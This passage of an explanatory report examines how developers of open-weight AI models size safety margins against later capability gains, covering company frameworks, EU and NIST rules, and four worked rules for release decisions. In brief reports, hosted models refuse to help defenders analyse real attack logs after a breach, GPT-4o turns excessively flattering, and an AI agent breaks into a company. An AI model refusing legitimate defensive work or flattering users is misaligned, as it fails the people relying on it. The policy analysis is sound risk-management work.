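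Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has no numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that set out the evidence about its models, the protections in place and the remaining risk. Multiples of effective compute appear only in a footnote, which uses them to explain what Anthropic would count as a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, not to set a safety margin. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and progress at double the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year.

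### Google DeepMind and the other frameworks

Google DeepMind began with a similar schedule. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It said it would design these early-warning evaluations to leave an adequate safety buffer before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a danger threshold. The factor of 6 was the interval between tests, and Google DeepMind did not give a size for the buffer. It later dropped the fixed schedule and now promises only "regular" evaluations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted this change against it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

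That study comes from SaferAI, which also produced the growth estimates used above. SaferAI graded the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers how a company accounts for post-training enhancements. For full marks, a company must either document how it includes them in its tests, or state the size of its margin for later enhancements and justify it with forecasts based on past progress. The margin should also depend on the kind of model, since extra inference compute can often improve a reasoning model much further.

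| Company | Accounting for enhancements | How often it tests | Matching an attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 25% |
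| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median score for enhancements is 5%, and no company scored above 50%. Microsoft scored 50% for promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check on progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but did not say how it would allow for enhancements between tests. OpenAI described its elicitation methods in more detail than any other company, but did not commit to a schedule.

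These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grading involves subjective judgment, and disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 of its framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. The criterion for enhancements makes up only 0.75% of a company's total score, based on multiplying the study's weights together.

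Companies may also have a legal reason not to publish a specific buffer size. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It is much easier to show that a company missed a promised sixfold buffer, as Anthropic's own review did, than to show that it missed an "adequate" one.

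### A buffer that lasts until the next test

All these schedules assume that the company will test the model again and can act on the result. Under version 1.0, if Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and add safeguards quickly. Under version 2.2, if nothing else worked, Anthropic would go further and replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them.

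The buffer therefore must last only until the next test. Version 2.2 called for forecasts of improvement over the same short period. An open-weight developer cannot act on a later test, so its margin must last as long as people use the model. The table applies the growth rates from Lifland and colleagues to both cases.

| Growth in orders of magnitude per year | Gain in three months | Gain in six months | Gain in two years |
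|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1,600 |

The choice of growth rate changes the calculated margin by less than a factor of 2 over three months, but by a factor of 100 over two years. A company with a hosted model can tolerate a poor estimate of the growth rate because it tests the model again before the error becomes large.

Anthropic's buffer had to leave room for a fourfold increase from its own continued training. A finished open-weight model doesn't need that room unless an outsider pays for more pre-training, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Without such training, all of a sixfold margin could go towards enhancements. It would last about nine months at the central growth rate, about 16 months at the slowest and about six months at the fastest.

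Closed developers come closest to the open-weight problem when they plan for theft. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that it included headroom in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it past a threshold. It gave no figure for the headroom and said these future effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could release a level 3 model only if expert testers, allowed to modify it in all the ways the release permitted, found no practically important catastrophic misuse. Anthropic noted that this requirement might be difficult or impossible to meet if the weights were public.

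### The European Union's margin

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a safety margin in its rules for the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer who publishes the weights of such a model must still evaluate it, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

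Under the Code, a company sets criteria for acceptable risk and includes a safety margin when it applies them. The margin must suit the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The first is change in the source of the risk, and the Code's example is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment. The second is errors in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and the third is safeguards that people get around or switch off.

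This wording covers everything a margin for open weights needs to cover, but the Code gives no number, unit or method of calculation. It does mention the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider. A developer could act on that by measuring how far outsiders have improved an older open model since its release and comparing the result with what its testers predicted. The uncertainty about safeguards matters less in an open release if the developer has already tested the model without its refusals.

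### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under EU rules, a person or company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

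Nearly all the enhancements described so far fall well below that line.

| Enhancement or rule | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|
| LATS and other scaffolds or prompts | none |
| Fine-tuning on self-written programming puzzles | about 0.04% |
| Limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy | 1% of training cost |
| Orca | about 2.5% |
| Minerva | about 10% |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | about 20%, measured by cost |
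| EU guideline for modifiers | more than 33% |

The principle concerns capability, but the test measures only training compute. Minerva's fine-tuning had a compute-equivalent gain of over 67 on competition mathematics, but it would have needed more than three times as much compute to cross the threshold. A scaffold could never cross it, however much it improved the model, because scaffolding involves no training. For a model that cost $50 million to train, a modifier could spend more than $16 million on further training without becoming a provider.

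If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of that.

This test decides which modifiers have to do the paperwork, and a low threshold would burden thousands of small companies that adapt open models for harmless purposes. The Commission did not intend it to mark where a modification becomes dangerous, so a developer should not assume that modifications below the threshold are minor. The modifiers most likely to make a model much more capable with little compute have no duty under this test to assess the result, and criminals would ignore the duty anyway. The original developer's margin therefore has to allow for what both groups might do.

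### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published its voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk as a draft in July 2024. NIST advised developers to leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate at deployment and the most they are willing to accept, and to make the margin larger when the risk is more severe or less certain. It also warned that developers have very few ways to reverse the release of a model's weights.

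Together, these two pieces of advice imply a larger margin for open weights than for a hosted model with the same test scores, because an estimate that has to hold for longer is less certain. NIST left the size of the margin to the developer. Its margin is also one of risk, which depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it, and how much harm they could do. A compute-equivalent gain describes only what the model can do.

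### What open-weight developers have published

The most detailed policy written specifically for open weights comes from Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, argues that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. It also concludes that a developer should assess the most capability a well-resourced group could get by fine-tuning the weights, even if the released model does much less.

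Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend weighing four things when deciding how much to lower the threshold: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They call for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each, and give no number or formula. Two developers could therefore follow the framework carefully and arrive at very different margins for the same model. They also say that thresholds might rise over time as outside researchers find and fix problems, so the margin depends partly on defences that don't exist yet.

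The outcome is one of three zones. A developer may publish the weights in full only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that others might make from it. In the middle zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the highest it suspends the release. Staging gives some of the benefit of a retest, because the developer can observe the model in use before giving up control. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. However, each stage shortens the period that the margin has to cover by only a few weeks or months.

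Thinking Machines also favours releasing models in stages. In its July 2026 statement, it committed to choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to holding a model back if the evidence is too weak. It described the statement as "not a complete release standard". It left open, among other questions, what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and how uncertainty should affect that decision. Setting a safety margin requires answering both. The company plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping a release.

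Thinking Machines compared its Inkling models with open models that people could already download, so it didn't need a margin below an absolute threshold. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, ruled out this kind of reasoning. It measured risk against a world without other advanced AI, on the grounds that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable to release one's own. Anthropic now allows arguments based on what competitors' models already make possible, but if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and an independent trust must approve it. Thinking Machines called the finding that Inkling does not advance dangerous capabilities important but not sufficient, and expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

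Meta defines its thresholds by the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Meta acknowledged that the cost of misusing a model may fall over time, which few other companies did. But it would halt development only if a model "uniquely" enabled a threat, so a capability already available elsewhere might not count. It set no schedule for repeating its tests and no safety margin expressed as a multiple of compute. According to Z.AI and Concordia AI, Meta acknowledges in its newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring a model after release are still underdeveloped.

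DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires a documented margin but leaves its size to experts. In deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI relied partly on the scores of versions it had trained to be as dangerous as possible, but stated no allowance for later techniques. None of these developers has published a figure for how much it expects outsiders to improve a model after release, so nobody outside the companies can check later whether the allowance was large enough.

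## Four ways to set the margin, applied to one model

The hypothetical model from earlier completes 20% of a suite of dangerous tasks, and the danger threshold is 50%. On a curve with a slope of 1, it would need 24 times its training compute to reach the threshold. Its developer wants to publish the weights and has to decide whether this 24-fold margin is enough. The answer depends on which of four rules it uses. It could compare the margin with a fixed number, estimate how many years the margin will last, or try to use up as much of it as possible before release. Or it could set the threshold aside and ask whether the model adds anything to what people can already download.

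### A fixed multiplier

The simplest rule is to apply one allowance to every release. An allowance of 6, the size of Anthropic's 2023 buffer, permits this model's release, because six times the compute would bring its predicted score to only 35%. An allowance of 20 also permits release, but narrowly, with a predicted score of 48%. An allowance of 30 blocks it, with a predicted score of 52%. Published gains for single techniques fall on both sides of 24, so a developer could defend any of these allowances by choosing which technique to cite.

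To use the rule, the developer needs the slope for its own model family and some reason to think the allowance exceeds the remaining gain. The allowance is the same for every model, so it will often be too small for a lightly trained model and too large for one already trained extensively as an agent.

An allowance is also a prediction that outsiders can test. With an allowance of 6, the developer predicts that nobody will get the model above 35% on this suite. If someone publishes a fine-tuned version that scores 40%, the allowance was too small, and the developer finds out before anyone reaches 50%. It can then warn defenders and choose a larger allowance for its next model. An allowance that was too large takes longer to detect, because the evidence is years in which nobody comes close.

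Anthropic, the main supporter of this rule, gave it up after thirteen months. The rule may still appeal to regulators because an auditor can easily check a fixed number.

### A growth rate and a number of years

A fixed multiplier doesn't account for time. The developer could instead assume that new techniques add a certain number of orders of magnitude each year and calculate how long the distance of 24 will last. The table uses the three growth rates from SaferAI's write-up.

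| Orders of magnitude per year | Time to reach the threshold | Best score after six months | Best score after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 years | 25% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 29% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 0.9 years | 36% | 55% |

If the margin has to last one year, the model passes at the two lower rates. If the margin has to last two years, the model passes only at the lowest rate. If it has to last three years, the model fails at every rate.

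The growth rate is the weak point because, as explained earlier, it is largely guesswork. The calculation also assumes that the 20% score already includes every technique that existed on release day. If the developer left one out, outsiders can apply it immediately, and the margin will run out sooner than the table shows. The same will happen if AI agents speed up the search for new techniques. Over long periods the rule is probably too strict, because it assumes steady growth without limit.

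A developer can check the rate by retesting its own copy of the model with the newest techniques. On a suite of 100 tasks, sampling error is about 9 points in either direction, so the six-month scores are too close to distinguish the three rates. After a year, the scores of 31% and 55% are clearly different. By then it is too late to change the decision about this model, but the result helps with the decision about the next one.

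SaferAI favours this approach, since its grading of company frameworks rewards margins based on forecasts.

### Tested improvement plus a reserve

Suppose the developer's team spends two months fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks and building scaffolds for it, and the score rises from 20% to 35%. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 6, so the team's work alone uses up an allowance of 6. The model is now below the threshold by a factor of about 4 in compute. This factor is the reserve, and it has to cover everything the team did not try.

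Some of the methods the team did not try already exist. OpenAI, for example, said it had left out methods such as specialised hacking software and combinations with other language models from its worst-case training of gpt-oss. If a better team could have gained another factor of 2 with existing techniques, only a factor of about 2 is left for future ones, which lasts about four months at 1 order of magnitude a year. If the team missed nothing, the whole reserve lasts about seven months.

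The result depends on whom the team can stand in for. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four groups:

- ordinary users, who run what others have published
- skilled developers with one machine and standard fine-tuning tools
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- groups with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own

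As explained earlier, the strongest group can share its improved version with the rest, so the developer's team needs comparable resources.

This rule uses measurements of the release model, which can be imprecise. On 100 tasks, a score of 35% is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 44%, so the remaining distance could be from less than 2 to as much as 11 times the compute. The rule is too lenient if the team was weak, and too strict if the developer bases its estimate of the reserve on techniques the team has already applied.

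The timing of later improvements helps show what went wrong. If an outsider beats 35% within weeks using well-known methods, the team missed something. If beating 35% takes a year and a new kind of scaffold, the team did its job, and any shortfall was in the allowance for future techniques.

OpenAI came closest to this rule with gpt-oss, although it stated no reserve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) also calls tests under deliberate tampering necessary for judging an open model's real-world risks. Few developers publish results from such tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for open weights and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

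### Comparison with models people can already download

Suppose the strongest existing open model scores 33% after the same treatment by the same team. The new model's 35% puts it only 1.2 times closer to the threshold in compute, and a two-point difference on 100 tasks could easily be chance. If only added risk counts, the developer can publish.

Treating both models equally is very important. If the older model scores 25% as downloaded, and the developer compares that with 35% for its own improved model, the new release appears to add a factor of 3. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss had this flaw. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a developer that compares its unimproved model with someone else's heavily improved one could conclude that a considerable advance adds nothing.

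The argument for comparison is that withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not do without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another takes nothing from that state but may deprive defenders of a tool. Withholding is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others and enough permanent losses to outweigh what the defenders lose.

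Comparison also does not need a slope, whereas the results of the other three rules change considerably with it:

| Slope | Distance at 20% | Allowances that pass | Time to threshold at 1 order of magnitude a year | Reserve after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 590 times | 6, 20 and 30 | 2.8 years | 17 times |
| 1 | 24 times | 6 and 20 | 1.4 years | 4 times |
| 2 | 5 times | none | 8 months | 2 times |

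Thinking Machines relied mainly on comparison for Inkling, and Meta seems to favour it too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Meta wanted to make sure open versions of its new models would not add new levels of safety risk. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires a "reference class" of comparable models for each new model, and Meta promises to publish test results for both the new model and its reference class. The framework's formal threshold, however, depends on whether a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome.

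One objection to comparing scores is that two models with the same score may not be equally easy to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run of a simulated network attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but suppose a new model matched GLM-5.2's score at V4-Pro's price. A comparison of scores would show no added risk, even though an attacker could afford nearly 40 times as many attempts. Similarly, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so far more people could use a model with the same abilities that ran on a laptop. Thinking Machines did consider whether Inkling's accessibility, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

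Comparing a new model with the best open model can also be too strict. If the best open model scores 2% and a new one scores 5%, the new model clearly adds something, but it would still need nearly 900 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

Errors are hard to detect under this rule because the baseline keeps moving. One sign of an error would be that people who modify models for harmful purposes switch from older models to the new one, which would suggest that it offers something the comparison missed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a related criticism of OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, describing the comparison as based on a moving target and made without outside oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

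### How small steps add up

The most serious objection to comparison is that small increases add up over a series of releases. Suppose the best open model scores 20%, and developers consider an increase equivalent to 1.5 times the compute too small to matter. The next model can then score 23%. Eight such increases are equivalent to about 26 times the compute, so the eighth release passes the threshold. If a new model appears every three months, this takes two years, and each developer can truthfully report that its own model added very little.

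OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that individually acceptable increases can compound into a substantial total. Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend periodically reviewing whether the overall trend has changed the right threshold for release.

One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline. If developers compared every new model with the open models of January 2026 and allowed a total increase of 6, the first four steps in the example would pass and the fifth would not. This works only if most leading developers accept the same baseline. If only one developer stopped at the fifth step, a competitor might take it, and the first developer could then justify publishing its own model by comparison with the competitor's. Özcan and colleagues therefore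 want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

Comparison is safer as an addition to one of the other rules than as a replacement for them. When the harm would be severe, a developer could require both a sufficient distance from the threshold and a small increase over existing models. It should not release a model that is already too close to the threshold just because the increase is small.

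### When a permanent release stops needing a margin

Someone may still be running these weights in twenty years. If gains grew at a steady rate forever, every published model would eventually pass every threshold, and no open release could be justified. A margin for a permanent release therefore needs either a ceiling on the gains or a date after which this model no longer matters.

Diminishing returns could create a ceiling. Suppose new techniques add 0.6 orders of magnitude in the first year, and each later year adds half as much as the year before. The total approaches 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, and never reaches 24. If the first year adds a full order of magnitude instead, the total approaches a factor of 100 and passes 24 before the end of the second year. The yearly retests of an older open model described earlier would show whether the increases are shrinking.

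The other way to limit the period is to estimate when stronger open models will make this one irrelevant. AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If a closed model has just passed the threshold, an open one might follow within about seven months, and the developer's margin would have to last only that long. At the three growth rates, enhancements would add a factor of 2.2, 3.8 or 8.6 in that time. The original distance of 24 covers all three, but the reserve of 4 left after testing covers only the first two.

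This end date depends on several assumptions. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. It also measured only cybersecurity, so a developer could not use the same lag for biology. A stronger open model might cost so much to run that many people stay with the old one. If no closed model has passed the threshold yet, the developer has no date to count from.

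The end date also marks only when this developer's model stops making a difference, because by then someone else has published a model over the threshold. If every developer uses this argument, each is relying on another to publish such a model first, which it has decided not to do itself.

### The cost of a wide margin and of a narrow one

A developer that wanted to be safe for two years at the fastest growth rate would need an allowance of about 1,600. At a slope of 1, only models that score below 4% on the dangerous suite would pass. To pass, the developer in the example would have to train its model with about 1/66 of the compute. If the original took 10²⁵ FLOP, the smaller version would take about 1.5 × 10²³, roughly half what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Writing exploits and fixing bugs draw on many of the same skills, so a model that weak at hacking would probably be of little use to programmers.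 Applied generally, such a margin would block most of the open models that people find useful today.

The losses would be considerable. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b alone has more than 3 million downloads a month, and that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Defenders against cyberattacks would bear some of the losses. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models. Commey recounts that the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

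A wide margin also has little effect on developers who don't adopt it. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that restricting access to foreign open models would not work and that the United States should aim to have the best ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Commercial interests affect both sides of this debate. Commey points out that a company with a hosted model earns subscription revenue by keeping it closed, while a company that publishes weights can undercut its competitors and leave others to bear the harm from misuse.

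The argument against a narrow margin is that it risks a mistake the developer cannot reverse. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. If such a model supplied the last capability a group needed to make a biological weapon, the developer would learn of its error only after the harm had begun. *Beyond the Binary* therefore argues that a developer must not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely.

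The more severe the potential harm, the lower the acceptable chance of causing it. If a disaster would harm society 1,000 times as much as going without the model would, publication is worthwhile only if the chance that the model causes the disaster is below 1 in 1,000. If the harm would be only ten times as great, a chance of up to 1 in 10 is acceptable. None of the four rules produces a probability, but this calculation supports a much wider margin for biological weapons than for phishing emails.

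A wide margin could delay ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Commey modelled this with illustrative numbers in which those attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take nearly a year and a half. But withholding the model also stops opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with default safeguards gave the best outcome in 43.6%, and permanent control in 18.3%. With a wider range of assumptions, the two were almost level at 33.4% and 32.3%. These are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, so they cannot settle whether to publish a given model.

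In most of the remaining cases, the best policy was to give selected defenders early access and publish later. This does not increase the distance to the threshold in compute, but it can raise the threshold itself if defenders use the time well. In Commey's model, the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public is:

chance = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

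Here d is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, a is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and w is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative values (d = 2.5, a = 0.95), a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year head start 70%. With slower defenders (d = 0.5) and faster attackers (a = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. A developer that counts on a head start should therefore report how many systems defenders have protected, since little can be learned from the length of the delay alone.

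### What a written justification should contain

Whichever rule a developer chooses, it should write down its reasoning before release so that others can check it. Commey recommends a release memorandum that names the period it covers, the groups it affects and the evidence behind each estimate. The memorandum should also list events that would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model or a large fall in running costs. Once the weights are published, reopening the decision can change only the developer's advice to defenders and its plans for later models. Meta promises to disclose how its testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, how much time and money they spent, and what access they had. Outsiders need those details to judge a tested gain.

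The table shows what a justification for a safety margin should state, filled in for the hypothetical model.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The dangerous task and the reason for the threshold | Breaking into company networks; 50% of 100 exercises |
| Baseline | The version tested, what the developer had already applied, and the slope | Refusals removed, trained as an agent; 20%, with a slope of 1 |
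| Inference budget | Tokens and attempts allowed for each task | 50 million tokens, 12 attempts |
| Assumed actor | Skills, money, data and access | A team like the developer's own, with $5 million |
| Time span | How long the margin must last, and why it can end then | Seven months, when the developer expects stronger open models |
| Tested gain | What the team tried, and the result | Fine-tuning and two scaffolds; 20% to 35%, a factor of 6 |
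| Reserve | The distance left after testing | A factor of about 4 |
| Source of the reserve | What it has to cover, and the evidence for each part | A factor of 2 for untried techniques, from METR's work on GPT-4; 3.8 for new ones, at 1 order of magnitude a year |

In the last two rows of the example, untried and new techniques together require a reserve of 2 × 3.8, or nearly 8, but the model has about 4. Even at the slowest growth rate, the requirement is about 4.5, slightly more than the model has. On this evidence the developer should not publish the weights yet, although the model passed with fixed allowances of 6 and 20 and added almost nothing beyond the best open model. Meanwhile, the developer could offer the model through its own servers and use a longer test suite to learn whether the true distance is closer to 2 or to 11.
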